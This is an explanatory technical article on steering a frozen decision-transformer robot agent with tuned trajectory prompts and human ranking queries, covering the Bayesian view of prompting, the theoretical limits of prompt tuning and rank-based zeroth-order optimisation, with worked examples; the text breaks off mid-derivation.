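# Adapting a pretrained agent to human preferences with few ranking queries: how far a prompt can be steered

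## The frozen agent, its prompt and the ranking query

Prompt adaptation changes what a trained AI system does without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The developer freezes the weights after training, and from then on a user steers the model only through its input. The prompt is the part of the input that comes before the ordinary observations. For a chatbot it is usually text, and for a robot controller it can be a short recording of the desired behaviour.

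The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the weights on data from the new task or user. This requires storing a separate set of weights for every task. If the data are human preferences, it also requires a lot of them. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those rankings, and then they fine-tune the original model to score well on the second model's predictions. Prompt adaptation can skip both rounds of training and use each ranking to adjust the prompt directly. One person may then have to supply all the feedback, which limits the number of rankings to something closer to ten than ten thousand.

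One example is the half-cheetah, a simulated robot that is a standard test body in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The simulator's documentation, Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, describes a flat, two-dimensional robot with nine body parts and eight joints, which an agent drives by setting six torques at every time step. Suppose a frozen agent can already run at many speeds, and a person wants it to run at one of them, 2 metres per second. She doesn't know the number, but she can tell which of two runs comes closer to what she has in mind.

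### How the agent chooses an action

The cheetah's controller is a decision transformer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, recast reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, the problem a language model solves when it continues a text. Here the "text" is a trajectory, the record of one episode, written as a row of triplets $z_t$, one for each time step:

$$(z_0, z_1, \dots, z_T), \qquad z_t = (\hat R_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

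The state $s_t$ holds the positions and velocities of the body, and the action $a_t$ holds the six torques. The return-to-go $\hat R_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The network is trained by supervised learning on a fixed set of completed episodes, without trial and error, so the return-to-go is known at every step. The network predicts each recorded action from the returns, states and actions up to that point, and training reduces the squared error between the predicted and recorded torques.

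At run time the future rewards don't exist yet, so the user sets a target for the total return. The agent takes that target and the first state and outputs an action. The simulator produces a reward and a new state, the program subtracts the reward from the target, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the desired return to a command and the history to context.

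For the cheetah this command is nearly useless on its own. In the version of the speed task that comes with the software toolkit garage, the reward at each step is

$$r = -\,|v - v^\ast| - 0.05\sum_{i=1}^{6} a_i^2$$

where $v$ is the actual speed and $v^\ast$ the target speed. Every term is a penalty, so no return can exceed 0, whatever the target speed. A target return of 0 therefore amounts to "do this perfectly", with no indication of what "this" is.

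Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, supplied the missing information by placing a few time steps of demonstration in front of the history. They named the result Prompt-DT. With $K^\ast$ steps of demonstration (starred) and the $K$ most recent steps of the current run, the input is

$$(\underbrace{z^\ast_1, \dots, z^\ast_{K^\ast}}_{\text{demonstration}},\; \underbrace{z_{t-K+1}, \dots, z_t}_{\text{current run}})$$

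where each $z$ is a triplet of return-to-go, state and action as before, and the action in the last triplet is the blank that the network has to fill. That makes $3(K^\ast + K)$ items, or 75 with the values Xu and colleagues used for the cheetah, $K^\ast = 5$ and $K = 20$. The starred part is the trajectory prompt. They drew 40 target speeds between 0 and 3, trained on 35 of them and held out 5 for testing. In training, the prompt and the history always came from the same task, so the network could lower its error by picking up from the prompt which task it was in.

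Five steps are far too few for the agent to learn to run by imitation, so that ability must already be in its weights. But even a single step from the middle of a good run reveals the target speed, because the state includes the cheetah's forward velocity. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (2021) lists it among the state's 20 numbers for this task.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking*, tested such agents on the held-out speeds and got an average return of −146.6 without a prompt and −43.5 with a five-step prompt (closer to 0 is better). Longer prompts add little. When Xu and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 2 steps to 40, the return rose from about −45 to about −34, with most of that gain reached by 5 steps.

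Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning*, went further and removed the demonstration. They trained decision transformers on the task parameter alone, such as the target speed, and these did as well as or better than the ones with demonstrations on unseen tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that a decision transformer uses the demonstration to estimate the parameter. Their result shows only that the parameter is enough. A network given a demonstration might not compute the parameter internally, though it would be odd if it did something very different.

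Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, count among Prompt-DT's successors agents that take a learned task vector or an encoded text description instead of a piece of trajectory. In *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the description of a cheetah task gives the goal as "to maintain a target running velocity of 2 m/s". The person in the example can't write such a description because she doesn't know the number, and she has no demonstration to use instead, so she needs some way of searching for a prompt.

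### What there is to adjust

Each time step of a trajectory prompt contains one return-to-go, one state and one action. Hu and colleagues string all of these together into a single list and treat every entry as adjustable. The length of the list is the dimension $d$ of the search:

$$d = (d_{\text{return}} + d_{\text{state}} + d_{\text{action}}) \times K^\ast = (1 + 20 + 6) \times 5 = 135$$

The 20-number state belongs to the speed task. The standard half-cheetah has a 17-number state, which would make the total 120 instead of 135. Hu and colleagues put the adjustable share at about 0.03% of the model's parameters, which implies a network of very roughly half a million weights, tiny compared with language models. Although 135 is small next to the number of weights, it is rather large compared with ten rankings.

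The trajectory prompt falls awkwardly between the two well-known kinds of language model prompt, hard and soft. *The Prompt Report* (2024) defines a hard prompt as one made only of tokens that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, while a soft prompt's tokens may not correspond to any word. A soft prompt is a set of vectors, which developers can optimise directly without any underlying text, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, but nobody can read the result. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each vector of a tuned soft prompt with the nearest real token produces gibberish, and that feeding this gibberish back to the model loses the whole gain in performance.

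A trajectory prompt is at first rather like a hard prompt, since the simulated body passed through those states. Once a program alters the 135 numbers freely, nothing keeps them consistent, and the prompt in effect becomes a soft prompt. A joint's angle at step 3 no longer has to follow from its angle and velocity at step 2. In a task where every reward is a penalty, the return-to-go may drop from one step to the next, which can't happen in a real trajectory. Hu and colleagues plotted their prompts before and after tuning and found large differences in certain entries, but they grant that the plot is not directly interpretable.

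Some agents take a goal vector in place of a prompt with time steps. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ chooses its action from the current state $s$ and a goal $g$, and Song and colleagues note that a goal state can count as a special kind of prompt. For the cheetah, $g$ might be a short vector that stands for "2 metres per second". *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) applies the idea to frozen policies whose goal is a learned vector. The policy produces on the order of a hundred trajectories, and pairwise preferences among them are used to adjust $g$ while the weights stay fixed. As with a soft prompt, the search is over a list of free numbers that are input to a frozen function.

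### Ranking, and who does it

Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, gave the feedback a precise form. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be candidate prompts, and let $f(x)$ measure how far the behaviour under prompt $x$ falls short of what the person wants. An $(m,k)$ ranking oracle is anyone or anything that returns the $k$ best candidates in order. If its answer is the list $i_1, \dots, i_k$, then

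$$f(x_{i_a}) \le f(x_{i_b}) \ \text{ whenever } a < b, \qquad f(x_{i_k}) \le f(x_j) \ \text{ for every candidate } j \text{ left off the list}$$

The values of $f$ are hidden and may exist only in the person's head. With a (5,2) oracle, the person watches five runs and names the best and the runner-up. A comparison of two runs is the (2,1) case. Hu and colleagues use $m = k = 15$, which gives a complete ordering of fifteen candidates.

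A ranking query is one request to the oracle, and the query budget is the number of requests a user can make. The budget means little without the number of candidates per query. With a budget of ten queries, comparing two runs each time takes twenty viewings and settles ten pairs, while completely ordering fifteen runs each time takes 150 viewings and settles 1,050 pairs.

She ranks the runs instead of marking each one out of ten because, Tang and colleagues argue, an exact score often demands a lot of mental effort or expert knowledge, whereas putting things in order comes naturally. Scores also drift, so a 7 at the start of a session may be a 6 by the end, but an ordering stays the same under any stretching or shifting of the scale that keeps better runs above worse ones. A ranking doesn't show whether the winner was slightly better or far better, but this loss seems tolerable. On three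 simulated robot tasks, Tang and colleagues compared an optimiser that received only the order of five runs with one that received their actual rewards, and the two did about equally well. A program that never errs produced the orderings, so the result is evidence of how much information an ordering carries but doesn't test how well people produce one.

The same caution applies to much of what follows, because the ranker in these experiments is often a program. Hu and colleagues equate human preference with maximising reward, and their simulated ranker sorts the candidates by a known number that it computes for each. In the online version, this number is the total reward from running the agent in the simulator. In the offline version, the program compares the agent's predicted torques with those in recorded demonstrations of the target task, without letting the agent run freely, so it needs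 recordings of the behaviour the user wants. Hu and colleagues note that a human could do the ranking, but they leave trying this to future work.

Unlike a person, a simulated ranker can always distinguish a cheetah run at 1.93 metres per second from one at 1.92. It also sorts by the whole reward formula, including the penalty for effort. Six torques at full strength reduce the reward by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 per step, as much as missing the target speed by 0.3 metres per second. The simulated ranker would therefore place a gentle run at 1.8 above a violent one at exactly 2, while a person who cares only about speed would do the reverse.

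A little evidence suggests that such differences can spoil the outcome. Tang and colleagues improved pictures from an image generator using their own rankings, then repeated the exercise with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The images tuned to CLIP's score were sometimes worse than the starting images. This is only a handful of examples that the experimenters judged themselves, but the result is what one would expect.

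### One round with the cheetah

Hu and colleagues' method, Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer, uses these pieces in a loop. For example, the search might begin from five time steps of a recorded run at 1.2 metres per second. The program makes fifteen copies of this prompt and adds a little random noise to all 135 numbers in each copy. The frozen agent then runs once with every copy, which gives fifteen clips, most of them near 1.2, one at 1.1 and one at 1.4. The person watches the clips, without seeing the 135 numbers, and ranks them, with the 1.4 at the top and the 1.1 at the bottom. The program shifts the prompt towards the noise that produced the runs she liked and away from the noise that produced the others. The next round starts from the shifted prompt, and the loop repeats until the query budget runs out.

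Suppose the ranking queries run out after ten rounds and the cheetah is still running at 1.4. Perhaps no setting of the prompt's 135 numbers would make this agent run at 2, in which case more rankings wouldn't help and the weights would have to change. Or perhaps a good prompt exists, but ten orderings carried too little information to find it. Hu and colleagues describe this kind of difficulty when they mention that large modifications are hard with a limited number of queries. Retraining the agent would then be unnecessary, and more queries or a better starting prompt might be enough. The two failures look identical to the person ranking, so separate tests are needed to find out whether a suitable prompt exists for this frozen agent and, if it does, whether a few rankings can find it.

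## What a prompt can and cannot change in a frozen model

Before the first query, it is worth finding out whether any prompt could make the cheetah run at 2 metres per second. Nobody can try every prompt, so the answer has to come from what the agent encountered in training and what an input can do to a network with fixed weights. Researchers have studied both, mostly in language models and very small networks, and their results apply to a robot controller only with some care.

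### The prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, a program that assigns a probability to every possible task and revises these probabilities as data come in. The description follows from how training works. Each round clears the model's memory, draws a task $\tau$ from a pretraining distribution $P(\tau)$, generates a sequence from that task, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the sequence better. The measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each item that actually came next. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is

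$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

where $x_{<n}$ is the sequence so far. The formula takes the prediction that would be right for each task and averages these predictions, weighting each task by its probability given the data. A large enough network comes close to this average if its training converges. The pretraining tasks are then in the weights, and the context determines how much each of them counts.

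A prompt $s$ is extra context, so it changes the weighting. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\, P(\tau)$$

and a task with $P(\tau) = 0$ keeps probability zero whatever the prompt. On this account, prompting selects among behaviours that training has already put into the model.

Prompt-DT's training follows the same steps, with the target speed as $\tau$. The main difference is that a decision transformer minimises the squared error of its torques. Genewein and colleagues note that the theory extends to other measures of error, and cite earlier experiments in which such networks reached Bayes-optimal behaviour in decision-making as well as prediction. With squared error, the best output is the average of the torques that suit the speeds that are still possible. An average of several gaits may not be a good gait, which could partly explain why the cheetah did so badly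 without a prompt.

If the user wants a single task and that task had positive probability in pretraining, there is always a prompt of ordinary tokens that makes an ideal predictor's predictions nearly as good as those of a model that knew the task from the start. A long, typical sample of the task works because it is strong evidence for that task and shrinks the probability of every other task towards zero.

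Prompting may fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. If the pretraining distribution has a single peak (more exactly, if it and the likelihood are log-concave), the distribution after any prompt has a single peak too. A prompt can move or sharpen that peak but can't split it in two. Prompting may also fail when the task is substantially new, requiring behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture. An unseen value of a familiar quantity doesn't count as new. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a coin bias that training never happened to include, although it drew biases uniformly. By the same reasoning, 2 metres per second should be within the cheetah's reach even if none of its 35 training speeds was exactly 2.

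The obstacle with mixtures depends on what training covered. If pretraining used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both coins equally likely, so the mixture remains. Genewein and colleagues also consider Solomonoff's predictor, a theoretical mixture over all computable distributions, and show that for any computable target, some prompt brings the predictor close to it, though that prompt may have to be very long. They call several of their exceptions artificial. But a "single task" is whatever counted as one task in training. If the cheetah's training episodes had included runs that change speed halfway, a run at 1 and then at 2.8 metres per second would be a single task.

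### One coin and two coins

Genewein and colleagues tested the account by training small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence had 100 flips of a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, was drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor is Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of heads on the next flip as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ flips.

They then froze the networks and looked for prompts that would specialise them to one coin with a bias of 0.2. They tried all 64 possible hard prompts of six flips, and none reached the optimum. Laplace's rule shows why. Six flips with one head give a prediction of 2/8 = 0.25, and six with no heads give 1/8 = 0.125. New flips also change the prediction too easily. If the first flip after the one-head prompt is another head, the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 3/9, about 0.33. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads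 would give 21/102, about 0.21, and later flips would change that prediction much less.

A soft prompt of the same length did reach the optimum in both kinds of network tested, a transformer and an LSTM (an older design that carries a running memory from step to step). Its six vectors of 128 numbers each push the network's activations into states that no six real flips can produce. The networks kept predicting well for 200 flips, although the prompt was tuned on sequences of only 50.

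The tuning ran for 1,000 steps of 256 sequences each, 256,000 in total, and every step used the exact gradient, the direction in which the prompt's numbers should move. The experiment shows that a good prompt exists for this network, but ten rankings would supply only a tiny fraction of the information used to find it.

The next experiment used a mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.8 chance. For each sequence, a program picked one of them at random. A predictor that knows this can soon tell which coin was picked. After six heads and four tails, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the 0.8 coin, and the probability that the next flip is heads is about 0.76. Laplace's rule gives 7/12, about 0.58. A hard prompt can't correct this error. A prompt of mostly heads would worsen the predictions for the 0.2 coin, and one of mostly tails would worsen them for the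 0.8 coin. An even split would make the network more confident that the coin is fair, although neither coin is.

None of the prompts reached the optimum on the mixture. The six-vector soft prompt did better than no prompt, and lengthening it to 25 vectors helped only marginally. Training all the weights reached the optimum. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also reached it on the transformer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix.

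The Bayesian theory covers only hard prompts, because a soft prompt is unlike any data from training. The mixture result suggests that soft prompts run into the same limit, but another experiment suggests that they may not always. Genewein and colleagues tuned a soft prompt for a transformer with random, untrained weights and got close to the optimum both for the mixture and for uniformly random coins, although the predictions deteriorated quickly after the 50 flips used in tuning. An untrained network has no learned tasks to select from, so the soft prompt must have worked in some other way. Soft prompt tuning had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, and Genewein and colleagues say that the limits of the effect are unclear. A trajectory prompt of 135 freely adjustable numbers might therefore produce some behaviour that selection alone wouldn't allow, but it would be unwise to count on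 it.

### What the prompt does inside a transformer

The limits also have a mechanical side. A prompt affects the rest of the input through attention, the operation in which each position in a transformer takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. Let $x_0$ be the last position, $X$ the ordinary input and $P$ the prompt. For a single attention head,

$$\mathrm{Att}(x_0, [P, X]) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Att}(x_0, X) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Att}(x_0, P)$$

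where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. The prompt scales down what the last position would have gathered from the input anyway, and it adds a vector of its own.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed a task that no prompt of any length can solve. The task has only two examples, and both inputs end in the same token $x_0$. The vector $\mathrm{Att}(x_0, P)$ doesn't depend on the rest of the input, so it is the same for both examples. They chose the inputs and required outputs so that solving each example requires this vector to lie in a different cone of directions, and the two cones don't overlap.

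The proof covers one layer with one attention head. It assumes that the attention matrices have full rank, that the feed-forward block after the attention can produce the required outputs, and that each token has enough dimensions to keep the cones apart (four are enough if the feed-forward weights are small). In a test with three such datasets, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error, while training the feed-forward block brought the error almost to zero. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) later dropped most of these assumptions, allowed several heads, and ruled out even approximate solutions.

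Decision transformers normally stack several layers, so the argument doesn't directly extend to them. After one layer, the last position already contains different vectors for the two inputs, so the prompt's contribution can differ too. Wang and colleagues have a result for deeper networks, but it requires every attention and feed-forward block to shrink the distance between inputs. Under that condition, two different inputs can't produce the same output, whatever the prompt. The result holds only while the numbers in the prompt stay small. When Wang and colleagues tuned a soft prompt for the language model LLaMA 7B, the prompt's norm, a measure of its overall size, kept growing until the training error levelled off.

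Researchers disagree about how much a prompt can redirect attention within the input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi argued in 2024 that prompts can bring out skills a model already has but may be unable to teach tasks that need new attention patterns. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of this explanation. In its experiments with prefix-tuning, a variant that places adjustable vectors at every layer, the attention pattern changed a great deal but performance was still poor. Something else must then explain the poor performance, possibly $\alpha$, which shrinks when the input is long compared with the prompt. This should affect the cheetah little, because its history has a fixed length and the prompt always supplies 15 of the 75 items.

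### Universal in principle, limited in a given model

The same paper by Wang and colleagues also proves a universality theorem for prompts, which seems to contradict the two-example failure. The theorem covers functions that map one sequence to another and whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. For any such rate and any tolerated error, there is a single transformer that can approximate all of these functions, given a different prompt for each.

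The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. If the input and output are each one number rounded to one of ten values, there are $10^{10}$ functions. If they are each two numbers, there are $100^{100} = 10^{200}$. The proof gives every function its own prompt and sets the transformer's weights to look up the function for that prompt and apply it.

The theorem is that some transformer exists for which every task has a prompt, while the failure result is that for a given one-layer transformer, some task has no prompt. Both can be true, just as a computer can run any program and a pocket calculator can't, though both are made of the same kind of circuit. The catalogue also fits the Bayesian account rather well, since the universal transformer contains every behaviour from the start and the prompt only has to select one. Ordinary pretraining doesn't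 produce anything like this transformer. Meyer and colleagues calculated that a later construction of this type would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two input-output pairs of two tokens each, with tokens the size of those in BERT, a standard language model.

Their own theorems apply to any fixed transformer, with any number of layers. Suppose a prompt has $m_p$ tokens and has to make the model give specified outputs for $k$ inputs of $m$ tokens each. The number of pairs that it can reliably handle grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length:

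$$k = O\!\left(\frac{m_p}{m}\right)$$

The proof compares the number of distinct prompts with the number of possible sets of outputs. Prompts that are very close together produce nearly the same outputs, so only a limited number of prompts differ at a given precision. The number of possible sets of outputs grows exponentially with $k$, and once it exceeds the number of distinct prompts, no prompt can produce most of those sets. Meyer and colleagues also prove that $k$ has an upper limit that holds however long the prompt is.

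These theorems concern outputs with no pattern connecting them. The person steering the cheetah only wants one speed out of perhaps 30 that she could tell apart, and the agent already has a gait for each. The memory limits would matter if she wanted to specify the torques for thousands of unrelated states.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether any hard prompt of reasonable length solves a given task is NP-complete, even when the task is a single question with a single answer. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and none exists unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle in a specially built transformer, so it describes the worst case, and finding a prompt for an ordinary model may be much easier.

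Yu and colleagues also prove that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers with hard prompts of reasonable length. This doesn't contradict the universality results, because those constructions either use soft prompts or choose the transformer to suit the purpose, and they limit the functions or answers it has to handle.

A prompt can be too short or too long. If it is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades over the later parts of the answer. If it is far longer than the question, the model gives nearly the same response to all questions with the same length and last token. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, although Yu and colleagues show this only for particular transformers. They also find that, to be sure a prompt will work as well on new examples as on those used to choose it, the number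 of examples must be at least of the same order as the prompt's length. A long text prompt chosen from a few examples may therefore work only on those examples.

### How far prompting can fall behind fine-tuning

A user may be content with a prompt that does almost as well as fine-tuning. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, derived a bound on the difference for language models. In their set-up, a second, trainable model called the prompter rewrites the user's request $x$ as $x'$, and the frozen model $\pi_F$ answers the rewritten request. Training adjusts the prompter $\rho$ to earn a high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from a reference prompter $\rho_0$. Let $\rho^\ast$ be the best prompter under this rule, and let $\pi^\ast$ be the model that reinforcement learning from human feedback would ideally make out of $\pi_F$. The difference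 in average reward is at most

$$r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi^\ast(\cdot|x), \pi_F(\cdot|x))\big] + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \rho_0}\big[d_{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot|x), \pi_F(\cdot|x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\rho^\ast \,\|\, \rho_0)\big]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical and 1 when no answer can come from both. $D_{KL}$ also measures how far apart two distributions are.

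The distance between $\pi^\ast$ and $\pi_F$ is how much fine-tuning would change the model's answers, and no prompter can reduce it. The distance between $\pi_F(\cdot|x)$ and $\pi_F(\cdot|x')$ is how much the answers already change when the reference prompter rewrites the request. The term with the minus sign is a guaranteed gain, because $\rho^\ast$ is the best prompter after subtracting the penalty and its extra reward must therefore be at least as large as the penalty.

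Trivedi and colleagues infer that a limited departure from the reference prompter can be enough to match fine-tuning, because a large enough $D_{KL}$ reduces the bound to zero. That seems too hopeful, since nobody can choose $D_{KL}$ freely. If no rewriting of the request changes the reward, the best prompter is the reference prompter, the guaranteed gain is zero, and prompting achieves none of the improvement that fine-tuning would have. The bound can't show that prompting fails either, because the real difference may be much smaller. Trivedi and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work and accept that the frozen model's capabilities limit the method.

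In the experiments, GPT-4 compared answers produced with and without the prompter for four pairs of models on three datasets. The prompter won eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied the other. In a typical case, it won on 60 of 100 samples and lost on 24. The average reward also rose towards that of a fine-tuned model. The tasks were general requests to chat models, which instruction tuning covers, so we would expect good results under the Bayesian account.

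### A new speed, a new direction and a new skill

Robot controllers are trained on much less varied data than language models. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization* that prompts therefore play a different role in controllers than in language models. They say that a language model has enough knowledge for a prompt to draw on, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to imitate the trajectory in its prompt. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of trajectory prompts as long enough to identify a task but too short for complete imitation.

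Changing speed within the trained range is the easy case for an agent that already has the gaits, and a suitable prompt very probably exists. That prompt may still not match fine-tuning, because a real decision transformer only approximates the ideal predictor. On the cheetah's held-out speeds, Hu, Zhao and colleagues got a return of −39.5 with a rank-tuned prompt and −23.0 when they fine-tuned all the weights on plentiful data from the target tasks. At least part of that difference arose because the ranking method missed better prompts, since their own method, Prompt Diffuser, generated prompts that scored −35.3 with the same frozen agent.

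They also tested goals outside the trained range, using a simulated ant with eight joints that earns reward for moving fast in a given direction. The task has 50 directions, numbered in order of angle. They trained the agent on eight of them, ranging from 8 to 37, and tested it on directions 1, 4 and 41.

| What the frozen agent received | Average return on the three outside directions |
|---|---|
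| No task prompt | 52.7 |
| Expert demonstration as the prompt | 526.0 |
| The same kind of prompt after tuning by ranking | 540.8 |

The demonstration raised the return by 473 points and the tuning added about 15, so the demonstration accounts for 97% of the gain. The tuned prompts also stayed close to the demonstrations, with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. A prompt can evidently steer this agent in directions it never trained on. But the test provides little evidence about whether rankings could have done the same, because an expert had already demonstrated those directions. The simulated ranker also relied on expert recordings.

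"Outside the trained range" is also a milder condition than it sounds. Directions form a circle, and if the 50 numbers are evenly spaced around it, the three test directions lie in the gap between numbers 37 and 8, each within about 50 degrees of a training direction. The ant can already walk and has to do so at another angle. Hu, Zhao and colleagues give no fine-tuned result for these three directions, so we can't tell how much better the agent could have done.

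For the cheetah, the nearest equivalent would be a target slightly above 3 metres per second, where its training speeds end. The Bayesian account doesn't guarantee that a prompt for this speed exists, but the ant's result makes it plausible. A backflip is less plausible, because even if the prompt contained five time steps of another agent's backflip, no training episode would have taught the cheetah which torques come next. Running backwards would probably fail too, even though only the sign of the target speed changes, because an agent trained only on forward speeds has never had to produce a backward gait.

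Mixtures like the one in the two-coin problem also come up with agents. Suppose the person wants a cheetah that works out from its first few rewards whether to run at 1 or 2.8 metres per second, and then keeps to that speed. A prompt that combines time steps from both speeds might well make it run at a speed in between.

### Checks before the first query

1. Compare the wanted behaviour with the training tasks. If it is one of them or lies between them, a suitable prompt probably exists. If it lies a little outside, one may exist. If it needs movements or skills that no training episode contained, plan to change the weights.
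2. Make sure that it is a single behaviour. If the agent has to choose between two, look for training episodes in which it had to make the same kind of choice.
3. Compare the length of the prompt with the length of the input and output that follow. A short text prompt may lose its influence over a long answer, and a very long one may drown out the question.
4. Consider whether the prompt has to consist of real text or real trajectories. Freely adjustable numbers can pack more into the same length, at the price of a prompt that nobody can read.
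5. Try a few prompts from known tasks and see whether the behaviour follows them. If it doesn't, rankings are unlikely to help. If it does and doubt remains, a control run with plentiful feedback can test whether the target is reachable.

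## Turning rankings into a new prompt

If those checks suggest that a good prompt exists, the program still has to find it using only the person's rankings. Given fifteen clips of the cheetah ranked from best to worst, it must decide how to change each of the prompt's 135 numbers. The program has no formula for the shortfall $f$, which depends on the person's judgment, so it can't compute the gradient $\nabla f$. The gradient is a list with one slope for each number in the prompt, and it points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. With it, the program could lower $f$ by stepping the opposite way.

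Zeroth-order optimisation is searching without gradients. Most of its methods need at least the value of $f$ at every point they try. Tang and colleagues designed ZO-RankSGD (zeroth-order rank-based stochastic gradient descent), which needs only a ranking of those points. Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer applies this method to a trajectory prompt.

### From an order to a direction

One round starts from the current prompt $x$ and has five steps.

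1. Draw $m$ lists of random numbers, $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_m$, each with $d$ entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidates are $x_i = x + \mu\xi_i$, so the perturbation size $\mu$ sets how widely they scatter.
2. Run the agent with each candidate and ask the oracle to rank the results.
3. Break the ranking into pairs $(i,j)$ in which candidate $i$ is better than candidate $j$.
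4. For every pair, subtract the better candidate's noise from the worse candidate's noise, and average these differences.
5. Move the prompt in the opposite direction, by an amount that the step size $\eta$ controls.

The last two steps are

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E} (\xi_j - \xi_i), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta\,\tilde g$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the set of pairs and $|\mathcal E|$ is their number. An $(m,k)$ oracle supplies $km - k(k+1)/2$ pairs. A person who names the best two of five runs, in order, settles 7 of the 10 possible pairs, and only the order among the other three stays open. A full ranking of fifteen runs settles all 105.

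The program doesn't have to go through the pairs one at a time. A candidate's noise enters the sum with a plus sign for every rival that beat it and a minus sign for every rival it beat. In a full ranking, the candidate in place $p$ therefore gets the weight $2p - m - 1$. With fifteen candidates, that is −14 for the best, −12 for the second, 0 for the eighth and +14 for the last. Step 5 reverses the signs, so the new prompt is

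$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \frac{\eta}{105}\,\big(14\,\xi_{\text{1st}} + 12\,\xi_{\text{2nd}} + \dots - 12\,\xi_{\text{14th}} - 14\,\xi_{\text{15th}}\big)$$

For the cheetah, the noise used for the run at 1.4 metres per second gets the largest positive weight, and the noise used for the run at 1.1 gets the largest negative one.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a prompt consists of only two numbers and starts at $(0, 0)$. The ideal prompt is $(2, 1)$, and the shortfall is the squared distance from it, $f(x) = (x_1 - 2)^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2$, which is 5 at the start. The program has no access to the ideal prompt or to $f$. It draws three perturbations, with $\mu = 0.1$, and the person ranks the results.

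| Candidate | Noise $\xi$ | Prompt | Hidden shortfall | Place | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, −0.4) | (0.10, −0.04) | 4.69 | 1st | −2 |
| B | (0.2, 1.0) | (0.02, 0.10) | 4.73 | 2nd | 0 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.06, 0.08) | 5.09 | 3rd | +2 |

The three pairs give these differences, worse minus better:

$$\xi_B - \xi_A = (-0.8,\ 1.4), \qquad \xi_C - \xi_A = (-1.6,\ 1.2), \qquad \xi_C - \xi_B = (-0.8,\ -0.2)$$

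Their average is $\tilde g = (-1.07,\ 0.80)$. With $\eta = 0.3$, moving in the opposite direction takes the prompt to $(0.32,\ -0.24)$ and reduces the shortfall from 5 to 4.36.

The step improved the prompt even though it moved the second number in the wrong direction. The winner, A, happened to have a negative second entry, but its advantage in the first entry outweighed that. The step points about 63 degrees away from the direction of the ideal prompt. New noise in the next round can correct such errors. If the second round draws $(0.4, 1.1)$, $(0.1, -0.7)$ and $(-0.8, -0.1)$, the person will rank them in that order. The average is then $(-0.8, -0.8)$, the prompt moves to $(0.56,\ 0.00)$, and the shortfall drops to 3.07.

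B does not directly affect the first step, because it won once and lost once, so its noise cancels. A third candidate still helps a little, since the best and worst of three usually lie further apart than two candidates do.

### Why the average points downhill

The argument starts with a single comparison. Very close to the current prompt, $f$ is nearly a straight slope:

$$f(x + \mu\xi) \approx f(x) + \mu\,\nabla f \cdot \xi$$

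Candidate 1 is then worse than candidate 2 exactly when $\nabla f \cdot (\xi_1 - \xi_2)$ is positive. The direction $\hat g$ that comes out of the comparison is always worse minus better, so

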